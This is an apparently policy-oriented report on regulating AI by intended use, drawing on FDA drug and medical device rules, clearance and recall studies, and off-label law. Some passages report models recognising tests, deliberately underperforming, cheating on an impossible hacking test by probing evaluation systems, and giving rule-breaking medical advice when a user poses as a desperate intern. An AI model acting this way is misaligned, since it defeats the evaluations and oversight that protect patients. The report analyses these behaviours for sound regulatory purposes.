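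FEE's article praises this research as support for the view that the FDA is far too cautious. The research does support that view for the deadliest diseases, but the prostate figure suggests the opposite. The exact numbers depend on how one weighs a year of illness against a side effect, and the model leaves out money wasted on useless drugs. Still, the general result seems sound that the right standard depends on what people would have without the product. On the same evidence, medical advice from a model might deserve approval in a village with no doctor and refusal in a city with many.

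### Slow adoption, sector by sector

Economists have started to build models of the same choice for AI. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may or may not lead to a disaster. If it does, every sector using it suffers damage, and some of them cannot switch back. Society becomes more confident as time passes without a disaster. A sector should switch when

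this year's gain > chance of disaster this year × chance of being stuck × loss if stuck

The same approval rule applies here, but the probability improves as people wait. The sectors with the least potential damage should switch first. To get a sense of the timing, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20 percent chance that a disaster will ever happen, with an average wait of 20 years if it does. They also assume that a disaster would leave half the sectors using the technology stuck with it, and that the damage would be one to five times a sector's output. If the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year and the old one by 2 percent, full adoption should take about 40 years, with most of the switching coming late. Putting these numbers into their formula shows about 3 percent of sectors having switched after 20 years and 29 percent after 30.

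If the new technology grows by 3.8 percent instead, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster growth justifies slower adoption in the model because a more capable technology also does more damage when it goes wrong, and because the long-run gains are so large that a few years' delay loses little by comparison. This result depends on the damage being large. If the damage is smaller than the sector's output, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

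Without regulation, companies would adopt a new technology too early because they do not bear all the damage, and possibly in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman show that banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen can do better than no regulation. They see this as a foundation for the EU's approach of regulating AI by intended use. It also partly supports a use-by-use regime with generous exemptions, although a temporary ban by sector needs far less paperwork than a file for every use.

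The model's weak point is its assumption that society learns about the danger just by waiting, however few sectors use the technology. This is plausible for some risks, such as whether criminals can misuse a model, but learning how well AI advises patients requires using it with patients. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that experiments in a few sectors might change the answer. The 40 and 60 years are best read as illustrations, because the 20 percent comes from doubling a figure in a survey of AI experts and several other inputs are assumed.

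Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for learning both from use and from waiting. Their regulator faces a company that knows at least as much as it does and either bears too little of the harm or takes too much of the gain. Once the company has scaled up, it cannot scale back. They prove that the regulator gets the best guaranteed result by capping how fast the technology may grow and adjusting the cap as evidence comes in. This is the only such policy that the regulator would still want to follow later. In the model, a company that chooses to grow more slowly than the cap allows does so to keep its options open, which also benefits society.

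Drug trials expand in stages, from dozens of patients in phase 1 to hundreds in phase 2 and often thousands in phase 3. AI approval could follow a similar pattern. A regulator might allow an AI to give medical advice to 10,000 patients, then to 100,000 if the results were good, so that patients could use the product while evidence was still being collected.

### What would replace a trial

Some AI uses could go through an ordinary randomised trial. A regulator could have fifty clinics use a diagnostic model and fifty carry on as before, then compare how the patients do. Keeping the second group free of AI would be difficult because many patients would ask a chatbot anyway, given that health is already the largest subject in the ChatGPT conversations that Rutgers studied. The trial would then compare one model with another. The FDA's draft warns about a related problem in trials that aim to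 show a new drug is no worse than an old one, because similar results can mean that both drugs work or that neither does.

Giving the model a medical exam would be much cheaper, but an exam score is a surrogate endpoint. The draft guidance gives preference to direct measures of how patients feel, function or survive, and allows surrogates only when there is a scientific reason to think they predict those outcomes. A model that answers exam questions correctly can still fail to help a frightened patient who leaves out the important symptom.

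Showing that a harm is rare takes a very large number of test conversations. If testers see no cases of the harm in n independent conversations, they can be 95 percent confident that its true rate is below about 3 ÷ n. To show that fatal advice occurs less than once in 100,000 conversations, they would need 300,000 conversations without a single case. At that rate, a service with 10 million conversations a year could still cause up to 100 deaths. AI is easier to test on this scale than drugs are, because a company can run 300,000 simulated conversations quickly and no drug trial could enrol that many patients. But the calculation assumes that the conversations are independent. Simulated patients resemble each other more than real ones do, and 300,000 variations on the same few cases may all miss the same fault.

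A new version of an AI model puts the old results in doubt. When a drug company makes a small change, such as turning a tablet into a capsule, it can rely on the original trials as long as the new form produces similar levels of the drug in the blood. Nobody has found an equivalent measurement for AI. The regulator can rerun every old test on the new version at little cost, but the tests will only detect changes that their designers thought of. A sensible compromise would be to rerun the tests for every version and repeat the clinical trial only when the model's answers change noticeably.

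Unlike a drug, an AI model may be able to detect that it is being tested. Drug researchers only have to hide from patients and doctors who is getting the real drug. If a model can recognise a test, its good behaviour there is weak evidence of how it will behave afterwards. This matters because the safety of advanced AI increasingly depends on oversight, including audits before deployment, according to *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Models can also deliberately do badly on tests when prompted to, according to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of the institute's earlier work. A test for dangerous abilities could therefore miss them.

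Some models also cheat on tests. AISI describes a hacking test that was impossible to pass because of a setup error. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. AISI treats its count of cheating as a minimum because its monitor may miss cases.

The decision rule shows how much this can matter. Suppose a model is 80 percent likely to be safe before testing, and the bar is 0.9. A safe model passes the test 95 percent of the time. If an unsafe one passes only 10 percent of the time, a pass raises the probability of safety to

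0.8 × 0.95 ÷ (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.10) ≈ 0.97

and the regulator can approve. If unsafe models recognise the test and pass 80 percent of the time, the same pass only brings it to

0.8 × 0.95 ÷ (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.80) ≈ 0.83

and the regulator should refuse. Adding more questions of the same kind would not help much, because a model that recognises one will probably recognise the rest.

The best remedy is to make the test the same as ordinary use. In a trial in real clinics, the model sees real patients and has few signs that it is being tested, which is a good reason to prefer such trials to exams. This works for medical advice because a doctor can check the model's answers before they do any harm. The same method can't safely test whether a model would attack a power grid, because the model would have to be connected to a real one.

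## Medical AI devices: AI already approved by intended use

The FDA has been authorising AI one use at a time since 1995. Its public list of AI-enabled medical devices had 1,614 entries as of its 4 September 2026 update, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). The FDA's process is the closest thing to a working use-by-use regime for AI, although most listed products do one narrow job, such as marking suspected bleeding on a head scan.

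### When software becomes a medical device

In US law, a product can be a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The FDA infers that intention largely from the company's claims on the label and in its advertising. An app that counts steps to encourage exercise isn't a medical device, but the same app becomes one if the company starts advertising that it can detect heart failure from the way people walk, even if its code hasn't changed.

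Congress has excluded some software from the definition of a medical device, including programs for hospital administration and some tools whose advice doctors can check. Companies have good reason to keep their products outside the definition. In 2024, the glucose sensor company Dexcom added a generative AI feature that gives users wellness recommendations based on their data, and said it did not need to submit the feature to the FDA. MedTech Dive quotes a lawyer who thinks most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". General chatbots that give medical advice are also currently outside the FDA's remit.

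The drafters of the 1976 device law had physical objects in mind. Kim (2026), in *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI*, recounts how the FDA extended the law to standalone software in a 1987 draft policy. The year before, a professor of consumer economics had told Congress that officials seemed to regard software as "some kind of new bedpan". Kim thinks the agency repeated the mistake when it treated AI as ordinary software, because a trained model consists of statistical relationships rather than instructions that someone wrote. This difference matters little for deciding what a product is for, but much more when the FDA compares a new product with an old one, which is how nearly all medical AI reaches the market.

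### Three routes to market

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. A device's route to market depends on its class and on whether a similar device already exists. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) counted how many AI devices had taken each route by the end of August 2024.

| Route | Which devices | What the company must show | AI devices |
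|---|---|---|---|
| Premarket approval | High-risk devices | This device is safe and effective, usually with clinical trials | 2 |
| De Novo | New types with low or moderate risk | The device is safe and effective under the controls that the FDA sets for the new type | 22 |
| 510(k) clearance | Devices similar to one already on the market | The device is "substantially equivalent" to the earlier one | 877 |

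Another two devices were exempt, bringing the total to 903. The 510(k) share was 97.1 percent. In August 2026, Kim put the share at 96 percent of more than 1,200 devices.

To get 510(k) clearance, a company picks an earlier device, called the predicate, with the same intended use. If the technology is different, the company has to show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and doesn't raise different questions of safety. This saves a lot of work because once the FDA has decided how well software must detect bleeding in the brain, the next company with a similar product can aim for the same standard.

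However, small losses can add up over a chain of predicates. Suppose reviewers treat a device as equivalent if it finds at most 2 percentage points fewer cases than its predicate. If the first device finds 94 percent of cases and each of five successors is 2 points worse than the last, the fifth finds

94 − 5 × 2 = 84 percent

and would never have passed a comparison with the first. Reviewers could prevent this by comparing every product with the best one on the market, but the company proposes its own predicate. Windecker and colleagues point out that even a device its maker has voluntarily recalled can serve as one.

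Similarity to an earlier device can also hide a new danger. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, killed patients after its maker reused software from an earlier machine. Kim attributes the deaths to a failure to fully check whether the old software suited the new machine.

### What companies test before clearance

Windecker and colleagues found that the FDA's public summaries reported a clinical performance study for 505 of the 903 devices. Another 218 summaries stated that none had been done, and 180 had no information either way. Only 12 of the 505 studies were randomised trials. Another 41 followed patients forward in time without randomising them, 193 used past records, and the summaries did not give the design of the rest.

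In a study of past records, researchers typically run the software on stored scans for which doctors already know the answer. This is cheap and can show whether the software reads scans accurately, but not whether a busy radiologist will ignore its alerts or trust them too much.

The samples are often small as well. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, a study of 691 devices, found a median sample of 300 among those that reported one. Suppose 30 of those 300 patients have the disease and the software finds 95 percent of such cases in the long run. The margin of error is then roughly

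1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05 ÷ 30) ≈ 0.08

or 8 percentage points either way. A study that size could easily fail to distinguish a good product from a mediocre one.

Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered trial. Three of those trials mainly measured an outcome that matters directly to patients, such as survival, serious illness or the ability to carry on with daily life. For the 1,059 radiology devices, they found three registered trials of any kind.

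These figures are probably too low, because the search relied on links from the FDA's own summary pages. Windecker and colleagues had found 53 devices with a prospective study in a smaller, older set. But even if ten times as many trials had measured patients' health, they would cover only about 2 percent of devices.

Some devices don't need such a trial. If software measures the size of a heart chamber as accurately as a technician does by hand, researchers don't need to compare patient death rates to show that it works. The case for a trial is stronger when the software changes what doctors do, such as which patients they see first.

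### Recalls

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found that companies had recalled 60 of 950 AI devices (6.3 percent), some of them several times. About 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjusting for other differences.

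A later study weakens this apparent evidence that more testing before clearance would prevent failures. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, also found a large raw difference, with companies having recalled 7.8 percent of devices without a clinical study and 2.6 percent of those with one. Much of that gap disappeared once the researchers accounted for other characteristics. For a typical device in their model, the chance of a recall within a year was 4.9 percent without a study and 3.7 percent with one, and the plausible ranges overlapped almost entirely (1.6 to 16.8 percent and 1.2 to 12.7 percent).

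Hardware had a clearer effect. Companies recalled 12.1 percent of products that combined software with a physical device, but only 2.1 percent of standalone software. Standalone software may be safer, or its faults may be harder to see. A hospital will notice when a scanner overheats, but it may not notice that a program misses too many tumours, because each miss looks like ordinary bad luck. Lee and colleagues also had to leave out software updates that companies did not label as recalls, so their count would not include a dangerous fault fixed through such an update.

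A low recall rate is therefore weak evidence that the cleared products work well.

### Approving updates in advance

AI products keep changing, and the FDA partly addresses this by letting a company submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. The plan describes the changes the company expects to make, how it will test each one, and what could go wrong. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application.

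Suppose a tool finds collapsed lungs on X-rays from two brands of machine, and the company wants to retrain it on images from a third. Its plan might require a test on 1,000 new X-rays and allow release only if the updated tool finds at least 95 percent of the collapsed lungs and gives no more false alarms than before. If the update fails the test, the old version stays in use.

The first of these plans appeared as early as 2020, several years before Congress authorised them, according to the law firm Covington's briefing *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Such plans could greatly reduce an AI regulator's work. If one file with a plan covered all four versions of a model in a year, the earlier estimate of 80,000 files would fall to 20,000.

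That is still a lot of files, and the plans suit some changes much better than others. The maker of the X-ray tool controls the retraining and knows what it is trying to improve. But a company that builds a product on someone else's general purpose model may learn only that a new version is out. It can't describe the change in advance because the developer may not have decided on it yet. According to Digital Health Insights, the FDA is now asking, among other questions, what should happen when nobody can fully specify future modifications during testing.

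The plan could specify only the tests and allow the sale of any new version that passes them. This could work for a product with a small range of inputs. With a general model, the tests would have to catch every important way a new version might behave worse, including ways that did not exist when the FDA approved the plan. A plan also has to keep the device within its intended use, so it can't make a new use lawful.

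### FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

MedTech Dive reported that, as of September 2026, the FDA had not authorised any device that uses generative AI. The agency had given a few such products breakthrough designation, which gives a company more help from the FDA and faster review but does not allow it to sell the product. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), a company announcement from November, describes another such designation, for software that drafts radiology reports.

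On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The central difficulty is that reviewers usually test software on a representative sample of its inputs and outputs, and the FDA concedes that for generative AI the range "may be too large for such testing to be practical" (quoted in Eglovitch 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*).

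The agency suggests judging risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm would follow if somebody relied on a wrong output. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) sets out four levels of independence: the software may give information, direct someone to act, act under a health professional's supervision, or act alone. A program that books routine eye tests by itself could therefore be less risky than one that only tells a patient how much insulin to inject.

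The law firm Wilson Sonsini explains that the same output might carry a different risk for a patient than for a doctor, or for a generalist than for a specialist. A measurement that the user can't check can also be risky, even without a recommendation.

The FDA is considering a two-part approach to testing these products, loosely based on how doctors qualify. The first part would use benchmarks, which are reusable tests of whether the product avoids dangerous behaviour, does its clinical task well and keeps doing so in different conditions. Products that carry out tasks on their own would face extra tests. The second part, clinical confirmation, would check the product in realistic use. One method is shadow deployment, in which the software handles real cases but its answers do not affect anyone's care. Other methods use actors playing patients, panels of clinicians who judge the answers,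 or ordinary prospective studies.

Passing an exam is weaker evidence of competence for a model than for a doctor. A medical exam covers a small part of what a doctor has to know, but it works tolerably well because people who pass it have also spent years on wards under supervision, and examiners have long experience of how human students fail. Nobody has comparable experience with a newly released model. Shadow deployment is more promising because it tests the model on the cases the product will actually face, without bad answers harming anyone.

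The FDA also asks what the product should be compared with, a choice that could determine whether many applications are approved. The options include a panel of experts, typical clinicians, and the care a patient would get without the product, which might be none.

The agency would test the finished product rather than the underlying model alone, since instructions, safeguards and the user interface all affect performance. It proposes voluntary master files, in which the developer of a general model gives the FDA confidential information that device companies can refer to in their own applications. This would help because developers and deployers each hold only part of the evidence. But a developer that sells mostly to other industries may not bother to file one, and Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that a file would not authorise the model for any medical use.

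### More monitoring in exchange for less certainty

After release, a company might rerun the benchmarks on a schedule and whenever the underlying model changed. Independent clinicians could review samples of real conversations, and statistical checks could detect a gradual decline in performance. The FDA asks whether it could sometimes accept more uncertainty before release if the company did such monitoring.

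In principle, a regulator that can stop harm quickly can approve devices on weaker evidence. But of the 182 recalls that Lee and colleagues counted, 108 were still unresolved when their study ended, and 20 had been open for more than three years. Kim doubts that the FDA's surveillance is good enough to replace some premarket review. Lenz says that in guidance on other devices, the agency has offered to accept weaker premarket evidence in exchange for surveillance after approval, but in her experience it has been reluctant to do so.

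None of this is policy yet. The FDA states that the paper is not draft guidance and does not settle whether the agency has the legal power to do what the paper describes. Covington notes that after a similar paper on AI devices in 2019, the FDA took years to issue the main guidance.

### What doctors and businesses said

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The American Medical Association called for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting responsible innovation, a position compatible with both the FDA's paper and many alternatives to it.

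The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), the largest American business lobby, supports the two axes but wants clear criteria and worked examples, because two companies could otherwise describe similar products differently. It warns that if a small step along an axis brings a much heavier regulatory burden, companies will design products to avoid crossing the boundary rather than to reduce risk. It also asks the FDA to count advice to seek unnecessary care as well as failures to recommend needed care, since a program that sends everyone with a headache to the emergency department does harm even if it never misses a stroke.

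The Chamber objects most clearly to testing for general "competency". It wants the FDA to test whether a product can do particular tasks, such as gathering a patient's history or recognising when to call a doctor, under a defined intended use. It prefers this to a broader judgement about what a system can do, although businesses often oppose approval by use as too burdensome. One reason may be that a company can predict much better whether its product will pass a test on five named tasks than an open-ended test of clinical skill.

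The Chamber's approach is better for a product with five tasks. It leaves open what to do when patients ask for a sixth.

### TEMPO: use before authorisation

While it works on the rules, the FDA is letting some companies offer devices without authorisation through a pilot called TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes), which it announced in December 2025. MacKenzie, in *FDA Announces Pilot to Promote Access to Digital Health Devices*, explains that companies can ask the agency not to enforce certain requirements, including premarket authorisation, while they collect and share data on how their products perform. The pilot runs alongside a Medicare programme for people with chronic conditions. Hogan Lovells' *FDA opens a CMS-linked side door* describes the pilot as a way to use devices before authorisation.

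By September 2026 the participants included Limbic, whose AI voice agent provides cognitive behavioural therapy over the phone. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports that the FDA had authorised 1,430 AI devices by December 2025, none of them for psychiatry or behavioural health, so Limbic probably had no close predicate to cite.

The pilot could produce the missing evidence from real patients in ordinary care. But FDA Law Blog's *You Better Move Fast* (2025) questions whether the FDA has the legal authority to let some devices onto the market without authorisation while requiring it of similar devices outside the pilot. It also asks what happens when the pilot ends, since the FDA may find it hard to make a company withdraw a product that has been treating patients and earning money for years.

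Staged authorisation, also under discussion in the UK, could avoid some of these problems. The authorisation would expand in steps, like a drug trial, and unlike TEMPO, it would itself contain the limits. Lee and colleagues suggest a similar approach for AI devices in general, in which a clearance lapses unless the company produces confirming data.

### Why narrow products are easier to approve

The FDA's list grew from 950 devices in August 2024 (Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, 2025) to 1,614 about two years later, or by roughly 320 a year. This pace shows that approval by intended use can keep up with a busy AI industry, at least when most products resemble earlier ones. The 80,000 files in the earlier example would be 250 times the number of devices added each year.

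The market also differs from the market for general models. According to AuntMinnie, 740 manufacturers had made the devices on the list, and about two thirds of them had only one. A small company with one product can write down what it is for, collect a few hundred scans and find a predicate, a similar device already on the market. Approval by use has not shut such companies out. It has done less to make them prove that patients benefit, because most companies can show similarity to a predicate instead of running a proper trial, which also keeps reviews quick.

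A general model has no obvious predicate, meaning an already authorised device to which it can be compared. The FDA could authorise one generative product through the De Novo route and let later ones claim similarity to it, but two models with the same benchmark scores may fail on quite different patients. Two programs that mark bleeding on head scans are easier to compare, because both can be run on the same thousand scans, which cover most of what either program will do.

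Companies can get around this by building narrow products on a general model. Software that only drafts radiology reports has a stated purpose, a limited set of inputs and a radiologist who reads the result, whatever model it runs on. This is probably how generative AI will first win FDA approval, and it may be the most realistic form of use-by-use approval in other fields too. The drawback is that a hospital might buy ten separately approved products that all run on the same model, and a doctor who needed help with a task none of them covered would have to wait for another approval or use an ordinary chatbot.

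## Off-label use: what happens after approval

A doctor can open an ordinary chatbot for a task that none of her approved AI products covers. Drug law has dealt with a similar problem for decades, because a pill approved for one disease can be taken for another. Off-label use means using an approved product for a purpose, patient group or dose that the approval does not cover. In the US, a doctor may prescribe a drug off-label, but its manufacturer may not promote it for that use.

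### What doctors may do and companies may not

Gabapentin entered the American market in the 1990s as an epilepsy drug. Doctors who thought it might help a patient with migraine could prescribe it, but the company could be prosecuted if a sales representative suggested that use to them, even if the patient got better.

The law gets to this result indirectly. The Second Circuit explained in *United States v. Caronia* (2012) that the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act does not expressly forbid off-label promotion. The Act requires a label to give adequate directions for every intended use, and as with devices, a company's promotion can show which uses it intends. If the company promotes gabapentin for migraine, migraine becomes an intended use. The label has no directions for migraine, so the drug is "misbranded", and selling it across state lines is a crime.

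Congress generally did not restrict off-label prescribing because it did not want the FDA to regulate medical practice. The Supreme Court has called off-label use an "accepted and necessary corollary" of the agency's work. There are a few exceptions, such as human growth hormone, which nobody may distribute for unapproved uses in people. According to *Informed Consent and Shared Decision-Making*, the public commonly assumes that the FDA has approved every use of a prescription drug.

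### One prescription in five

The best-known estimate of off-label prescribing comes from *Off-label prescribing among office-based physicians* (Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford, 2006). It used a national survey in which 3,500 randomly selected doctors reported on their patients over two consecutive days in 2001 (Los Angeles Times, 2006). The researchers took the 100 most common drugs and 60 others, and sorted each pairing of drug and diagnosis by whether the FDA had approved it and how much evidence supported it.

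About 21 percent of uses, an estimated 150 million that year, were off-label. Of these, 73 percent had little or no scientific support.

0.21 × 0.73 ≈ 0.15

Roughly 15 percent of all uses were both unapproved and poorly supported. For gabapentin, 83 percent of use was off-label, partly because its maker promoted it illegally. The company later pleaded guilty to the illegal promotion and paid about $430 million.

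The study did not measure whether patients were harmed. Radley told Dartmouth Medicine that off-label uses are not all bad or careless but may carry greater unknown risks.

A newer study, *Prevalence and relationship with health of off-label and contraindicated drug use* (Blankart and Lichtenberg, 2025), suggests the share has not fallen. It compared 1.6 million American prescriptions from 2016 to 2021 with the drugs' labels. The off-label share was 25 percent if a labeled use could match any of the patient's recorded conditions, but about 43 percent if it had to match the condition linked to that prescription. A regulator's estimate of unlisted AI uses would likewise depend heavily on how well anyone records what the user was trying to do.

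In the same study, 54 percent of prescriptions went to someone with at least one condition that the label warns against. This was more common among on-label prescriptions (56.2 percent) than off-label ones (48.8 percent), so an approved use can still be a bad idea for a particular patient.

### Does the label or the evidence protect patients?

Most American doctors do not have to write down why they prescribe a drug, so it is hard to compare the harm from on-label and off-label use. Doctors using one electronic records system in Quebec had to give a reason for every new prescription, as The Hospitalist explains. In *Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events*, Eguale, Buckeridge and colleagues (2016) used those records to follow 46,021 adults who received 151,305 new prescriptions between 2005 and 2009. They counted an adverse event when a patient stopped a drug because of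 a bad reaction or had an allergic reaction.

About 12 percent of the prescriptions were off-label, and four fifths of those lacked strong evidence. The event rate was 19.7 per 10,000 person-months for off-label use and 12.5 for on-label use. Over a year, that works out as follows:

Off-label: 19.7 × 12 ÷ 10 ≈ 24 events per 1,000 patients

On-label: 12.5 × 12 ÷ 10 = 15 events per 1,000 patients

After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found a 44 percent higher rate for off-label use. The increase was 54 percent for off-label uses without strong evidence and 10 percent for those with it. The 10 percent increase could easily be due to chance, since the plausible range ran from 12 percent lower to 38 percent higher. That range is too wide to prove that well-supported off-label use is as safe as approved use, but the strength of the evidence seems to matter more for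 safety than whether the use is approved.

If the legal status of an AI use depended only on whether it was on a list of permitted uses, an unlisted use that three hospitals had studied carefully would have the same status as one a user had just thought of.

Blankart and Lichtenberg found that people with more off-label prescriptions were in worse health and spent more on care. These patients may well have been sicker to begin with, because doctors often prescribe a drug off-label after the approved ones have failed. Blankart and Lichtenberg adjusted for 477 medical conditions but still describe their results as correlations.

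### Children, cancer and fen-phen

A ban on off-label use would hurt many patients who have no good approved option. Companies have often left children and pregnant women out of trials, and a rare disease may have too few patients for a large trial. *Influence of data disclosures on physician decisions about off-label uses* cites estimates that 50 to 75 percent of cancer therapies are off-label and that 62 percent of children's outpatient visits lead to an off-label prescription. Off-label use also starts quickly. *Off-label policy through the lens of trazodone usage and spending* cites research in which off-label use made up as much as 43 percent of a new drug's prescriptions within six months of approval.

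Drug labels often leave out uses that doctors have known for years to work, partly because of money. Once a drug is off patent, a company that pays for a trial in a new disease shares the benefit with every rival that sells the same pill, so companies rarely pay for the trials needed to change the label.

The fen-phen disaster shows how off-label use can go wrong. The FDA approved phentermine in 1959 and fenfluramine in 1973, each for short-term weight loss. In 1992 a study of 121 people reported that the two together helped patients lose weight with fewer side effects. The study was far too small to find a rare harm, and the FDA never approved the combination, but diet clinics advertised it widely and doctors wrote millions of prescriptions. Many patients took the drugs for much longer than the few weeks on the labels.

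In July 1997 doctors at the Mayo Clinic reported unusual heart valve disease in 24 women who had taken fenfluramine with phentermine. Fenfluramine and a close relative, dexfenfluramine, came off the market that September. The company that sold them eventually set aside about $21 billion for claims.

The ban on promotion did little to prevent this because it applies to drug companies, and much of the enthusiasm came from doctors and clinics. Requiring a prescription did not protect patients from heart valve damage either, because no doctor knew about the danger. The damage causes no symptoms at first, and each doctor saw too few patients to notice a pattern.

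In 2020, the FDA approved fenfluramine again, for seizures in a rare form of childhood epilepsy, on the condition that patients have regular heart scans. The drug's risks outweighed its benefits for someone who wanted to lose ten kilograms, but not for a child with constant seizures. This is a strong argument for approving each use separately.

*Safety of Off-Label Pharmacological Treatment in Pediatric Neuropsychiatric Disorders*, a study of 230 patients at an Italian children's hospital, found no overall link between off-label prescriptions and adverse reactions. But the odds of a reaction were about six times higher for children on two off-label drugs, and 15 times higher for those on three. The estimate for three drugs is very rough, with a plausible range from about 3 to 87. Children on several drugs are also usually sicker, which may explain part of the difference.

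AI products are easier to combine than drugs. A company might have one approved agent that reads invoices and another that makes payments. If it connects them, a forged invoice can trigger a payment that no person has checked, even though each agent is doing what the regulator approved.

### How the ban on promotion weakened

For years the US government enforced the promotion rule with large settlements. Pfizer agreed to pay $2.3 billion in 2009, and Abbott $1.5 billion in 2012. The largest was GlaxoSmithKline's $3 billion in July 2012, which also covered a failure to report safety data. A successful drug can earn that much in a year, so some companies may have treated the settlements as a cost of doing business.

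Five months later a much smaller case weakened the rule. Alfred Caronia sold Xyrem, a powerful sedative that the FDA had approved for certain symptoms of narcolepsy. Its active ingredient is GHB, known as a date rape drug, and its label carried the FDA's most serious warning. Caronia suggested unapproved uses to a doctor, including fibromyalgia and chronic pain, and called Xyrem "a very safe drug". The doctor was secretly helping the government record him. A jury convicted Caronia of conspiring to sell a misbranded drug.

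The Second Circuit threw out the conviction two to one on free speech grounds. Doctors could lawfully prescribe Xyrem for fibromyalgia, and academics could lawfully recommend it, so the court saw little sense in punishing a salesman for saying the same thing. The ruling does not protect false or misleading promotion, but the government had not argued that his statements were either. The judges suggested other ways to limit off-label use, including disclaimers, a cap on the number of off-label prescriptions, and a ban on the most worrying uses, like the existing one for growth hormone.

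Judge Debra Livingston dissented. She thought the jury had convicted Caronia of conspiring to sell the drug for uses not covered by its label, and that his words were only evidence of that intent. She wrote that companies would have little reason to seek approval for other uses if they could promote any use once they had approval for one. A hardware store may sell turpentine but not as a cure for pain, although no law stops a customer from using it as one. She also doubted that a cap would work, since it would require collecting data from countless doctors and patients.

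Her argument about incentives is the stronger one, at least for a system that relies on companies to pay for evidence. The majority answers that if the government is worried about a use, it should restrict the use itself.

The FDA has since become more relaxed about what companies tell doctors. Its *Communications From Firms to Health Care Providers Regarding Scientific Information* (2025) lets a company send doctors journal articles, clinical guidelines and textbook material about unapproved uses, with its own summaries. The studies must be scientifically sound, and the company should disclose what a doctor needs to judge them. If the company follows the guidance, the FDA does not intend to treat the mailing alone as proof that the company intends a new use. McDermott Will & Emery's *FDA Relaxes Critical Positions on Use of Scientific Information in Off-Label Communications*, a law firm's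 briefing, describes the guidance as a retreat from the agency's 2023 draft. The FDA published the guidance in January 2025 but said it was not yet for use because the White House budget office still had to review its paperwork requirements.

The guidance covers communications with health professionals who prescribe or administer treatments, so it gives no similar assurance about advertising to patients. It also repeats a 2021 clarification that is important for AI: a company does not intend an unapproved use of its approved product merely because it knows doctors prescribe it that way.

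### Pesticides and cattle

American pesticide law takes the opposite approach and binds the user. Every label carries a warning that using the product in a way the label does not allow breaks federal law, which EPA's *Introduction to Pesticide Labels* sums up as "the label is the law." A beekeeper who treats her hives for mites with a product labelled only for cattle breaks federal law, even if an approved hive treatment has the same active ingredient or she misread the label.

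The rule allows some flexibility. Unless the label says otherwise, a farmer can use less than the stated dose, or spray a listed crop for a pest the label doesn't mention. A private user normally gets a written warning before a fine. The rule is still difficult to enforce because inspectors cannot watch every hive.

Pesticides justify a stricter rule than medicines because much of the harm falls on people other than the user. Spray drifts onto a neighbour's field, and residues end up in food. A patient who takes a drug off-label bears most of the risk herself, after talking to someone with medical training.

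Veterinary medicine falls between the two. A vet may prescribe an approved drug for an unapproved use in an animal only under conditions set by law, and regulators ban some of these uses in livestock because people will eat the meat. A farmer generally can't make that decision without a vet. So American law already has a rule that reserves unapproved uses for a licensed professional.

### Nobody writes a prescription for a chatbot

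A person who wants an off-label drug has to find a doctor willing to prescribe it, and often an insurer willing to pay. The doctor has trained for years and can lose her licence. A chatbot user only has to type a different question, which costs nothing, and she may not realise that she has left the approved use.

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it said that more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health and wellness. ECRI, a nonprofit that studies patient safety, ranked misuse of AI chatbots as the top health technology hazard for 2026, according to eMarketer's *Watchdog raises concerns over consumer use of health AI chatbots*. It noted that the popular chatbots are neither designed nor regulated for healthcare.

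*Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2025) tested whether written instructions could keep a general model within the kind of advice that the FDA does not regulate. The researchers told 2024 versions of GPT-4 and Llama-3 that they were support tools without FDA authorisation and must not give specific directives, especially in an emergency. They then asked each model about preventive care and about five emergencies, including a stroke and an opioid overdose, and repeated each scenario five times.

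Both models' final answers on preventive care followed the rules, although Llama-3 sometimes began a forbidden answer and then replaced it with a refusal. In the emergencies, GPT-4 gave device-like advice every time and Llama-3 did so 52 percent of the time. Adding 48 examples from FDA guidance did not change the overall rates. When the researchers posed as a desperate intern, 36 to 80 percent of answers broke the rules, depending on the model and the instructions.

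Weissman and colleagues call such answers "off label" and judged all of the advice clinically appropriate. That judgment is hard to accept for Llama-3, because their table lists aspirin among its suggestions for a stroke, a severe allergic reaction and an opioid overdose. Aspirin can make a stroke much worse if the cause is bleeding, and it does nothing for an overdose. GPT-4 did better, advising naloxone for the overdose and adrenaline for the allergic reaction.

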